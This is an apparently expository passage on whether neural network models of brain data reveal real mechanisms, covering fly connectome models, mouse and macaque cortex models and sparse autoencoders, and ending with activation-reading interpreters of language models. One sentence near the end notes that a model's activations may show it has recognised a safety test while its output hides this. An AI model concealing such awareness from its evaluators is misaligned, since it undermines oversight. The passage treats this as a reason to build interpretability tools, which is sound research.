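Even when unlimited data would favor one mechanism, researchers may pick the wrong one from the data they have. *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (Genkin and Engel, 2020) studied this problem with a model that people can interpret directly. It represents the state of a group of neurons as a ball rolling through a landscape while being pushed at random. The ball's position sets the firing rate, and each valley is a state in which activity tends to settle.

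Genkin and Engel generated spikes from a landscape they had chosen, then used an algorithm to fit a second landscape to those spikes step by step. Partway through, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one. As fitting continued, it developed features that the true landscape didn't have. Its predictions of held-out spikes hardly changed, so a long series of different landscapes looked about equally good.

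Researchers usually keep the model that best predicts held-out data. When Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new spikes from the same landscape, this procedure sometimes yielded a nearly correct model and sometimes one with spurious features. Held-out data are noisy too, so when many models have almost equal scores, noise can determine which one scores best.

This problem is milder than that of A and B, which no amount of recordings would solve. When the algorithm received new spikes at every step, which imitates unlimited data, it reliably recovered the true landscape.

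Genkin and Engel's remedy is to split the data, fit each part separately, and compare landscapes of equal complexity, measured by how much structure the landscape imposes on the ball's movements. Real features recur in both parts while noise differs, so simple landscapes match, but beyond some level of complexity they diverge because each has begun to fit the noise in its own part. The researchers keep the most complex model they reach before the landscapes diverge.

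They tried this on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. It was unclear whether the neurons switch between two stable states or fluctuate around one. The best-predicting landscapes differed between parts of the data, but the landscapes chosen for consistency had two valleys, which supports switching. However, the method protects only against features that come from noise. If an unrecorded region were raising and lowering the neurons' firing, it would affect both halves of the data, and the same misleading valleys could appear in each.

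### Benchmarks with a known answer

Models with different mechanisms can also score well on co-smoothing, the standard test in which a model predicts the activity of hidden neurons from that of visible ones. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, simulated a system that cycles through four states, with each neuron's probability of spiking depending on the state. They then trained 400 models with between 4 and 15 states on the same simulated spikes, and all 400 scored well at co-smoothing.

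To see what the models had learned, the study tried to recover the true states from each model's internal states, and the internal states from the true ones. The true states could be recovered fairly well from any of the models, but many models also had states that could not be recovered from the true ones. One model contained the correct cycle plus a side branch leading into it that the real system does not have. The extra states gave the same predictions as genuine ones, so they did not make the model's predictions less accurate.

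Dabholkar and Barak found a test in which extra states make a model's predictions less accurate. They freeze the model and fit a new output for neurons that were not in its training data, using only a few trials. Suppose a new neuron fires with a probability of 0.5 at each of two moments, and the researchers have six trials. If the model uses the same state at both moments, the fit can pool all 12 observations, and the estimated probability is typically off by about 0.14. If the model uses a separate state for each moment, each estimate relies on only six observations and is typically off by about 0.20.

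Among the simulated models with near-perfect co-smoothing, those that did well with few trials had fewer states that the true system lacked. This few-trial test can be run on real recordings because it doesn't require knowing the true system. But it favors simpler models, and the true mechanism isn't always the simplest. It couldn't distinguish a circuit in which A drives B from one in which B drives A, since neither has unnecessary parts.

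Versteeg and colleagues built a larger set of tests. They trained artificial networks on tasks, generated spikes from the networks' activity, and used the spikes to test whether other models could recover how the networks worked. They scored each model on how well it reproduced the true firing rates and on how much of its internal activity could be explained by the original network's activity. A low score on the second measure means that the model's internal activity has features that the network's lacks.

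In one test, Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS, the 2018 model of neural populations, to simulated spikes from an artificial network that remembers a stimulus by the timing of its activity relative to a background rhythm. As they made LFADS larger, its score for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while the share of its internal activity that the true system could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The drop was small, but it affected the interpretation. LFADS's internal activity made the network appear to store the stimulus in its average firing rates rather than in the timing of its activity. Choosing a version of LFADS by its predictions would have meant choosing one of the more misleading ones.

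In a test based on arm movements, Versteeg and colleagues gave the models the true inputs, including muscle lengths and hand position. Even a simple linear model, which had failed on easier tasks, seemed to recover the network's activity. Much of what it appeared to have learned about the circuit was probably already present in the inputs.

### Does a wiring diagram settle it?

If researchers knew every synapse, they could rule out any proposed circuit that includes a connection the brain lacks. The fruit fly's visual system is good for testing how much this narrows the possible circuits, because anatomists have mapped it in detail and physiologists have measured many of its neurons.

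Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network in which every simulated neuron stands for a real one. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns that correspond to facets of the eye. The influence of one neuron on another is

influence = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

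The anatomical map gives the number of synapses, and the chemistry of the cells gives their sign. The strength per synapse is unknown, but it is the same for all pairs of neurons of the same two types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but either group may be stronger or weaker than five synapses from a different cell type. That leaves only 734 numbers to find, including a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type.

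Unlike the foundation models, this network was trained without recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues showed it clips from an animated film and adjusted the 734 numbers until a small decoder attached to it could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. They did this 50 times from different starting points. They then compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

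Physiologists had established for 32 cell types whether they respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but chose the 734 numbers at random, the network still predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well, but it predicted responses to motion poorly. The wiring and its signs were therefore enough to predict the brightness preferences, but predicting motion responses also depended on training for the task.

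Even with both constraints, more than one solution was possible. In some models, the T4c cells preferred upward motion, as they do in flies. In others they preferred downward motion, and in a third group they had no preference. The average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models that preferred downward motion were only about 0.4 per cent worse than those with the correct preference. They had also swapped the roles of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4. Each version was a coherent mechanism for detecting motion with the fly's wiring.

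Theory suggests that this problem is common. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) describes the range of solutions that remain when the connections are known but the properties of individual neurons are not. An abstract of their work on the seminar site World Wide (2024) explains that wiring often doesn't determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task. A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence which others, but how a neuron responds also depends on properties that an electron microscope doesn't measure.

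The wiring diagram itself contains errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that reconstructions of the circuit flies use to track their heading differ about as much as individual flies do. It also reports that these differences break trained models of the circuit.

### Fifty answers to one question

Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower error on the task tended to have more realistic T4 and T5 cells, with a correlation of 0.60. They suggested ranking models by task error to find the ones most likely to be right. This would be useful because task error can be calculated even for circuits that nobody has recorded.

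In *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, Karaneen and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion by retraining sets of models under nominally identical conditions. The new models did about equally well at the task, but the group with the lowest error didn't reliably have the tuning that physiologists had measured. Tiny changes in performance reordered the groups, as might be expected given how close the correct and backwards groups were in the original set.

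Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, experimented on the 50 original models by switching off cell types and connections. One question was whether the models depend on the same cells:

| What Dhawan tested | Number of models, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| With T4 and T5 switched off, the output still matches the intact model's on at most 2 of 8 clips | 40 |
| With T4 and T5 switched off, the output still matches on at least 6 of 8 clips | 2 |
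| The known motion pathways alone preserve the tuning of at least 6 of the 8 T4 and T5 subtypes | 4 |
| A step-by-step search finds a limited set of cell types that preserves it | 25 |

Most of the models therefore rely heavily on T4 and T5, as one would hope. But the decoder reads T4 and T5 directly, along with 26 other inputs, so switching off T4 and T5 may damage the readout as well as the circuit. The models differ much more in which other cell types T4 and T5 depend on. In the 25 models where the search succeeded, it added a median of seven cell types to a common core. The added types included Mi1 in all 25 models, but Mi4 in only 17 and Mi9 in 16. The search failed in the other 25 models, but suitable sets may still exist for them, because the search added one type at a time and stopped after 15.

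Still, in 35 models the known motion pathways preserved more tuning than any of 20 random selections of the same number of cell types. So the real anatomy influenced most of the models but did not restrict them to one way of using it.

Dhawan measured tuning against each model's own intact behaviour, so a model could pass with cells that prefer the wrong direction. Across the 50 models, 190 of the 400 T4 and T5 subtypes had a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the one in real flies. Random guessing would give about 100. In the ten models ranked best by the error score supplied with them, 51 of 80 subtypes were within 45 degrees. Lappalainen and colleagues concentrated on their ten best models, which partly explains why their results look better than those of the whole ensemble.

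The models also failed a test based on fly behaviour. Real flies turn when they see a motionless pattern that shades gradually from dark to light and then abruptly returns to dark, and they largely stop turning when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted beforehand that at least 35 of the 50 models would output motion in the direction flies turn. Only three did for each of the two versions of the pattern, and none did for both. Training the networks to estimate motion accurately may have led them to output no motion for still pictures, but Dhawan didn't test that explanation.

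In another illusion, a moving pattern seems to reverse direction when its bright and dark parts swap at each step. As many as 46 of the models showed this illusion at one speed. Ordinary image networks trained on the same task without any fly wiring also showed it, so the illusion is poor evidence that a model works like a fly.

The fly model still passes part of the fifth test by design, because its cells have counterparts in the animal and anyone can use it to predict the effect of silencing one of them. But analysing a single trained copy is not enough to establish how the fly detects motion, since another copy with the same wiring and nearly the same score would have led to a different conclusion.

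### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion allows a cleaner test than any brain because scientists agree on the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the training set was large, with up to 20 billion tokens for a network about the size of the language model GPT-2. The network's predictions were highly accurate.

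Vafa and colleagues then asked what the network had learned, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They give a trained network a little data on a new task and watch how it extrapolates. Here the task was to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law is

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should need few examples to get the forces right everywhere.

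The network predicted the forces incorrectly. Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression, an algorithm that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. The algorithm returned a nonsensical formula that included the sine of the reciprocal of another sine and nothing resembling an inverse square. Different samples of solar systems gave different formulas, so the network had not learned a single law, even an incorrect one.

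This is partly a problem of identifiability, meaning that the recordings may not determine which mechanism produced them. Kepler found that a planet circling one star follows an ellipse, and a network trained on enough of the path can fit that ellipse and extend it without computing any force. Newton's law predicts the same positions. The predictions differ if someone changes the system, for example by doubling the star's mass halfway through an orbit, because Newton's law accounts for the new mass and the old ellipse does not.

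*From Kepler to Newton* replies that the failure says more about how the network was built than about transformers in general. It treats positions as continuous numbers instead of separate tokens and adds noise to the past positions during training, after which a transformer learns to fit ellipses. To get it to represent forces, a further restriction was needed, which was to let the network see only the most recent positions. The reason is easy to see from the approximate rule for a short time step:

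next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse. It lacks only the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The reply shows that a predictive network can learn something like the mechanism if its builders rule out the alternatives. But they knew which alternative to rule out because they knew the physics. For a piece of cortex, nobody knows in advance whether to limit a model to recent activity, or which neurons to limit it to, and a wrong restriction would exclude the true mechanism.

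The same problem arises with real data on genes. Biologists have trained foundation models on measurements of gene activity in huge numbers of single cells, and one hope is that these models will predict what happens when a gene is switched off. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews the results so far. An analysis of the models' attention patterns found that they mostly reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. The models also don't yet outperform simpler baselines at predicting the effects of perturbations. Such a baseline may simply add the effects of changing two genes separately to predict the effect of changing both.

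Genes A and B could replace neurons A and B in the table above without any other change. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research can't extract a mechanism that a model never learned, so they want training to encourage reusable mechanisms. They seem right about the orbit network, but if two sets of reusable mechanisms predict the same observations, training on those observations still can't reliably select the correct one.

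### What narrows the options

Recordings can constrain some features of a network's connections more than others. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* examined about 4,500 simulated networks that gave nearly the same responses. The responses tightly constrained some combinations of connections but allowed others to vary widely on one side of a limit. A researcher might therefore be able to establish that a certain connection must exist without knowing its strength.

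More recordings of the same kind help when the ambiguity comes from noise, as in Genkin and Engel's simulations. More varied inputs can also help identify causes. If a flash of light excited A and had no other route to B or H, it would work like an electrode stimulating A, and B would fire in response only if A drives it. It is hard to know that there is no other route, because neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex share many of their inputs.

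Harder tasks seem to make trained networks more alike in their dynamics but less alike in their connection weights. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, after training 3,400 networks on four neuroscience tasks of varying complexity. The result supports the argument that hard tasks force networks and brains towards the same computation, but it weakens the case for inferring the brain's synaptic connections from a trained network.

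Sparse wiring also helps, because each missing connection leaves one fewer strength to infer. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They gave a second network the first one's pattern of connections, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Giving the second network a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

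The most efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart is to record a few more neurons, provided they are the right ones. In the example of A and B, recording H would help a lot. If H drives both neurons, A's activity adds nothing to the prediction of B once H's activity is known. Recording H might be more informative than recording a thousand other neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's results support this more generally. In their simulations, recording a small subset of neurons removed the ambiguity that remained when the wiring was known, and their theory can be used to choose which neurons to record first.

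Real T4c cells in the fly prefer upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues discarded every model whose T4c cells did not, and the models that remained also had the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9. Measuring one cell type settled the preferences of all three because the models' errors in these cells were linked.

Discarding models only works if one of the candidates is correct. In the digit experiment, one always was, because the second network had the same design as the first. The fly model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how neurons respond from one moment to the next. If the real circuit depends on them, none of the 50 models has the full mechanism, no matter how many measurements it matches.

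## What is found inside the trained brain models

A trained network is much easier to study than a brain because researchers can record every unit, repeat any stimulus exactly and switch off any part. But they often use methods that neuroscientists developed for brains, so it matters whether those methods can reveal how a system works even with complete data.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

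In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Other people had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated version to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each moment when a transistor switched on as a spike.

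Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic circuit, and stores the result. The arithmetic circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to a description like this.

One experiment tested the effect of removing each transistor on its own. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped only one or two games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which some games need while starting up and others don't, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

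The other methods also found real patterns that said little about how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | Physically, there is only one type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong preferences in a few transistors | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
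| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions, some of them real | The method missed an obvious influence in Pitfall |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

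The test was a little unfair to the methods. The chip only started up games, which uses many of its functions at once. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also applied each method without a hypothesis about the chip's design. Someone who suspected that part of the chip was an adder could have controlled the inputs to that part and checked whether the outputs were sums.

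Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from processors to brains, which are noisier and far more complex. Processors are more similar to trained networks, since both are artificial and open to any experiment. However, nobody designed a trained network's internal workings, so there is no manual to check a proposed explanation against.

### Examining the mouse model as a physiologist would

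In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex stage by stage. They presented drifting stripes and moving fields of dots and lines to the model, and sampled 2,000 units at each stage they studied. They compared these units with existing recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex of mice.

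Their main tools are two ways of reading one table of responses. Suppose three units respond to four stimuli like this:

| | Stripes moving left | Stripes moving right | Dots moving left | Dots moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |

In a decoding manifold, each column is a point. The two kinds of stripes lie at (9, 8, 1) and (8, 9, 1), close together and far from the dots. If stimuli form separate clusters like this, it is easy to tell from the activity which pattern was on the screen.

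An encoding manifold turns each row into a point instead. Units 1 and 2 lie close together because they respond alike, and unit 3 lies far away. Separate clusters suggest distinct types of unit, while a continuous spread means one kind of response changes gradually into another. Bertram and colleagues also accounted for how each response changed over time.

A response trajectory tracks the activity of all the units from frame to frame during one stimulus, so the response is a path instead of a point.

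In real mice, both the retina and the visual cortex separate the stimuli well, but their encoding manifolds differ. Retinal neurons form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while neurons in the primary visual cortex form a continuous spread.

The model didn't reproduce this progression. Its first stage, the convolutional encoder, contained a large group of units that responded strongly to every pattern and direction. Bertram and colleagues found nothing like them in the retina, which this stage might be expected to resemble. Some cortical neurons are similarly unselective, but they are inhibitory cells that don't form a separate group from more selective ones.

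The unselective units were a side effect of how convolutional networks handle the edges of a picture. A filter at the border needs values from beyond it, so the network fills in artificial ones, and their influence spreads inwards from layer to layer. When Bertram and colleagues sampled units only from the middle of the feature maps, the unselective group disappeared. They kept the edge units in their main analysis because these are part of the network's normal operation, but this mismatch results more from image borders than from how the model processes motion. Even without the edge units, the model differed from a real retina in a more important way. Activity in its late encoder hardly changed during a stimulus, while activity in a real retina develops in a way that depends on what the animal sees.

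The recurrent stage, which carries information from one frame to the next, came closest to the cortex. Its units preferred particular directions or orientations, and the unselective group was gone. Bertram and colleagues also averaged four standard measures of similarity between the model and the brain, and tested how well a simple classifier could identify which of 11 patterns the model was watching:

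| Stage of the model | Similarity to retina | Similarity to primary visual cortex | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Encoder, layer 8 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Readout | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Output | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The recurrent stage best matched both the retina and the cortex, so the model's stages don't correspond to those of the visual system.

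The four measures behind these averages do not all rank the parts of the model the same way. The one that compares how activity changes over time gave the first encoder layer a score of 0.91 for similarity to the cortex, above the recurrent stage's 0.88. Bertram and colleagues think the first layer's score is misleading because drifting stripes repeat, so activity in that layer just loops. Without this measure, the first layer's average falls to 0.08 and the recurrent stage's to 0.42, which makes the recurrent stage stand out more clearly.

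Bertram and colleagues measured how tightly the trajectories for similar stimuli bundle together and how often trajectories cross. The bundles were about as tight in the recurrent stage (0.12) as in the cortex (0.14), where lower is tighter. But by their measure, trajectories in the cortex crossed about 150 times as much as those in the recurrent stage. Noise in the recordings could account for some of the crossings, but they doubt that it accounts for all of them, because noise should have made the trajectories erratic from the start, and the crossings came mostly near the end.

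The readout's organisation was the least brain-like. Its units fell into separate clusters, almost one for each feature map, and units within a map responded nearly identically. This is partly expected, because a convolutional feature map applies the same filter everywhere in the picture. The model then predicts each mouse neuron's response with a weighted sum of these many specialised maps. The outputs form a continuous spread like the cortex's, but too many of them respond with a brief burst that fades. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the readout fits the recordings without adding biologically meaningful computation. So although the 512 readout weights that predicted cell types and connections carry information about real neurons, the features they multiply probably don't correspond to the cells that supply those neurons with input.

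Bertram and colleagues propose adding recurrence to the early encoder, imitating the retina's amacrine cells, which connect neighbouring pathways. They also propose giving the readout fewer features and forcing it to mix them. They haven't built this model, so it is unknown whether it would predict as well, but there is some reason to expect lower accuracy. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which pushing a model's outputs towards the cortex's pattern of population activity made the model less accurate.

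### Equal scores, different insides

Bertram and colleagues studied only one model, so they couldn't tell which of its features any good predictor would share. Lima and colleagues trained eight models on the same recordings from three mice that moved freely around an arena. The models differed only in the network that processed each video frame.

To find out what the models represent, Lima and colleagues froze them and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on their internal activity. One probe was trained to identify the angle of a set of stripes from eight possibilities. Probes generally performed better on models that predicted neural activity better. The correlation between probe performance and prediction was 0.79 for stripe angle and 0.88 for detecting a faint target. For the direction of moving dots it was 0.69, which was not quite significant with eight models.

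The better predictors also spread their activity over more dimensions, as the cortex does. Lima and colleagues measured this with the rule

variance of dimension *k* ∝ 1 / *k*^α

where the dimensions are ranked from most to least variable. If α is 1, which is about the value in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the 200th dimension has a tenth of the variance of the 20th. If α is 2, it has only a hundredth. The models had higher values of α than the cortex, but the more accurate ones came closer.

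These trends favour the optimistic argument that better prediction brings a model closer to the brain. But two of the models had almost the same prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, while probes identified the angle of the stripes with 78 per cent accuracy in the first and 61 per cent in the second. Each accuracy figure is an average of only three training runs, and the lower one varied quite a lot between runs. Still, someone comparing only the prediction scores would have missed this difference. A probe also shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it to predict anything.

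### Compressing a black box

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 60 million parameters to predict the responses of neurons in the macaque's visual area V4, and then compressed it into models about 5,000 times smaller, one for each neuron. Their work is the best reply so far to a common criticism of large brain models, that neuroscientists have replaced one system they don't understand with another.

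According to the study's 2023 preprint, Cowley and colleagues trained a large model on 44 recording sessions from three monkeys, using about 78,000 different images. The model passes an image through part of the object-recognition network ResNet-50 and then averages the predictions of many smaller networks. To compress it, they trained a five-layer network to reproduce its predictions for a single neuron across 12 million images. They then removed filters that contributed little and retrained the network, stopping when accuracy began to fall. The typical compact model had 164 filters, few enough to show in one diagram.

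| Model | Share of explainable variance captured in a typical neuron |
|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 |
| Compact models | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 features with a weighted sum | 0.45 |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |

The last row shows why the large model was still useful. A small network can predict a V4 neuron well, but the recordings alone were too few to train it. The large model supplied millions of training examples.

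The figure of 5,000 comes from comparing a model of one neuron with a model of all of them. Compact models for all of the roughly 220 test neurons, at about 12,000 parameters each, would have 2.6 million parameters in total, about one twenty-third as many as the large model. But the neurons don't need entirely separate models. Cowley and colleagues also built a version in which all the neurons shared their first three layers. With ten filters in each shared layer, it already predicted better than the ResNet-50 features, and the improvement began to level off at about 50 filters per layer.

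The compact models had a common structure. Their early layers contained many similar filters, and the number of filters dropped sharply between the third and fourth layers. Cowley and colleagues call this drop the consolidation step. Each model combines the shared features in its own way there, which gives the neuron its preference.

Researchers worked out the computation in detail for a model that prefers small dots. Four of its filters each detect one curved corner of a dot's outline, and two inhibitory filters detect long edges. Suppose each corner filter contributes 1 unit. Around a small dot, the four contributions overlap and add up to 4. There are no long edges, so the inhibitory filters subtract little, perhaps 0.5, and the model responds strongly. Around a large dot, the corners are too far apart for their contributions to overlap, so each spot gets only 1. The inhibitory filters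 detect the long edges and subtract perhaps 2, which makes the total negative, and the network sets it to zero. A tiny dot activates the corner filters too weakly to produce much of a response.

This account passes de Regt's test of intelligibility because anyone who understands it can predict, without running the network, that the model would respond more to large dots if the edge filters stopped working.

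Cowley and colleagues checked the explanation by switching off filters in the model. Removing one filter in the fourth layer abolished the preference for small dots. They could remove about 40 of the 54 filters in the third layer and keep most of the preference, so only a dozen or so were important for it.

Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models' predictions on real V4 neurons. Photographs that the models picked from a set of 500,000 evoked about 2.4 times the average response to random photographs. Images designed from scratch evoked about 2.5 times the average, although the models had predicted that these would work much better than the photographs. Models in the Harvard experiments on image control had likewise overestimated responses to unnatural images. In another test, the researchers changed photographs so slightly that they looked almost the same. Changes meant to excite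 a neuron raised its response by 84 per cent on average, and changes meant to suppress it lowered the response by 33 per cent.

The experiments with images support the models' predictions about what V4 neurons prefer, and the preprint reports that some real neurons prefer dots. The experiments don't show that those neurons work by combining corners and subtracting edges. A different small network might respond to the same dots through a different computation, and all the compact models started from the same five-layer design. Compression also doesn't explain how the large model works, since it may compute the same predictions differently from the compact models.

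The method provides a specific, falsifiable hypothesis. It predicts that a dot-preferring neuron in V4 should receive excitation originating in corner detectors and inhibition originating in detectors of long edges. Single neurons in earlier visual areas should also send signals to many V4 neurons that have different preferences. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing this by tracing connections and by perturbing the circuit. The published study extends the compression beyond V4 to the primary visual cortex and the inferotemporal cortex.

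### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models often try to separate the features mixed together in a network's activations without changing the network. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that turns a list of activations into a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. It must also be able to rebuild the original list from the longer one. Researchers hope each entry in the longer list will stand for one recognisable thing.

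Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a version of the behaviour decoder POYO+ that also identified visual stimuli. This version was trained on calcium recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The autoencoder converted the 64 numbers at the end of the transformer into 192, of which at most 20 could be active at once, and then rebuilt the 64 from these. When the decoder used the rebuilt numbers, its accuracy at identifying the direction of drifting stripes fell from about 45 per cent to a little over 40 per cent. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

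The new units were more selective than the original ones. A typical original unit responded to 90 per cent of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, and a typical new unit to 40 per cent. But a unit that responds to 16 different stimuli is unlikely to represent a single feature.

Freeman and colleagues then switched off units in the decoder. Removing those associated with one direction made the decoder worse at identifying that direction and had little effect on the others. They also switched off units associated with SST or VIP cells, two types of inhibitory neuron. The recordings came from mice in which only selected cell types glowed, and a classifier could often identify the recorded type from the decoder's activity. Removing the SST units lowered the classifier's accuracy on SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and barely changed its accuracy on VIP recordings. Some information about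 SST cells remained because other units carried information about both types.

The results for direction reveal little about the mouse. POYO+ was trained to predict direction, and the autoencoder sits just before its output, so one would expect some units there to represent it. Freeman and colleagues even used the decoder's own predictions to determine each unit's preferred direction. The cell-type results are more interesting because the decoder was not trained to predict cell type. But the classifier might have relied on any difference between the two sets of recordings, such as how many neurons they contain.

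*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in language models, automated interpretability scores do not distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. Freeman and colleagues compared their new units with the decoder's original ones. A further check would be to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of POYO+, which would show how much of the selectivity depends on what the decoder learned from the mouse recordings.

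Researchers have also begun to use sparse autoencoders on models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) applies them to two models, CBraMod and REVE, using recordings made during tasks such as mental arithmetic and imagined speech. One of its three datasets has only nine people, five of them in the training set. With so few people, a feature that seems to represent a task could easily reflect quirks in one person's recording instead.

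Sparse features can also help to interpret brain scans. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses features from a language model to predict fMRI responses to sentences. In 144 of 160 voxels that earlier research had linked to abstract content, features related to emotion predicted a stronger response. The autoencoder had found these features without any brain data, so the agreement with earlier findings is encouraging. But the features describe the sentences, and a feature could predict a voxel's response merely because it correlates with whatever the voxel responds to, as the number of letters in a sentence correlates with the number of sounds.

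Freeman and colleagues compare switching off units in their decoder to classic experiments in which researchers damage part of a brain, but the two can have quite different effects. Silencing the SST cells in a mouse would probably make the neurons those cells inhibit fire more, and the change would spread through the circuit. When Freeman and colleagues switched off the SST units in POYO+, the recorded neural activity did not change, and the decoder only lost some of its information about which cells it was reading.

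## How interpreters trained on AI activations work and how they are tested

When researchers use a sparse autoencoder on a language model, someone still has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. An activation-trained interpreter, a model trained on another network's activations, instead describes those activations in words or answers questions about them.

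A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer revises the list, and the model uses the last version to choose the next token. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers with 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces nearly 15 million. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to decode.

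A model's activations may contain information that its output leaves out, such as signs that the model has recognised a safety test. Researchers can detect a single property with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, but they need labelled examples for each new property. An interpreter that takes questions in plain English could in principle answer ones it wasn't trained on.

### One question, step by step

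Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters of this kind. Suppose they want to know whether a language model, the target, registers a film review as positive:

1. They give the review to the target and record its activations at one layer, say for three tokens.
2. They write a prompt for the interpreter, which they call the oracle. It contains the layer's number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
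3. While the oracle processes this prompt, software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at one of the placeholders.
4. The oracle writes an answer. During training, an algorithm compares it with the known answer and adjusts the oracle to make the known answer more probable.

The rule for the third step is

new activation = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where *h* is the oracle's own activation, *v* is the recorded one, and the bars stand for a list's length as an arrow in space. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 200), the rule keeps its direction, shrinks its length to 5, and gives (3, 9). Activations from different layers vary greatly in size, so without this scaling some would swamp the oracle and others would hardly register.

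The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, so it can already process English and its activations are similar to the target's. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights. For Qwen3-8B, this took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

Training also requires questions with known answers. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt produced these for LatentQA, the 2024 method on which Activation Oracles build. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, they had a commercial language model write prompts that give the target model some attribute, along with matching questions and answers. For example, if the prompt tells the target to talk like a pirate, the trainers know the right answer to a question about its tone.

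Karvonen and colleagues combined the LatentQA data with two other kinds of data. The first was yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. The second was a task in which the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply examples of this task without human labels. The combined data contained about a million examples.

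### Training without known answers

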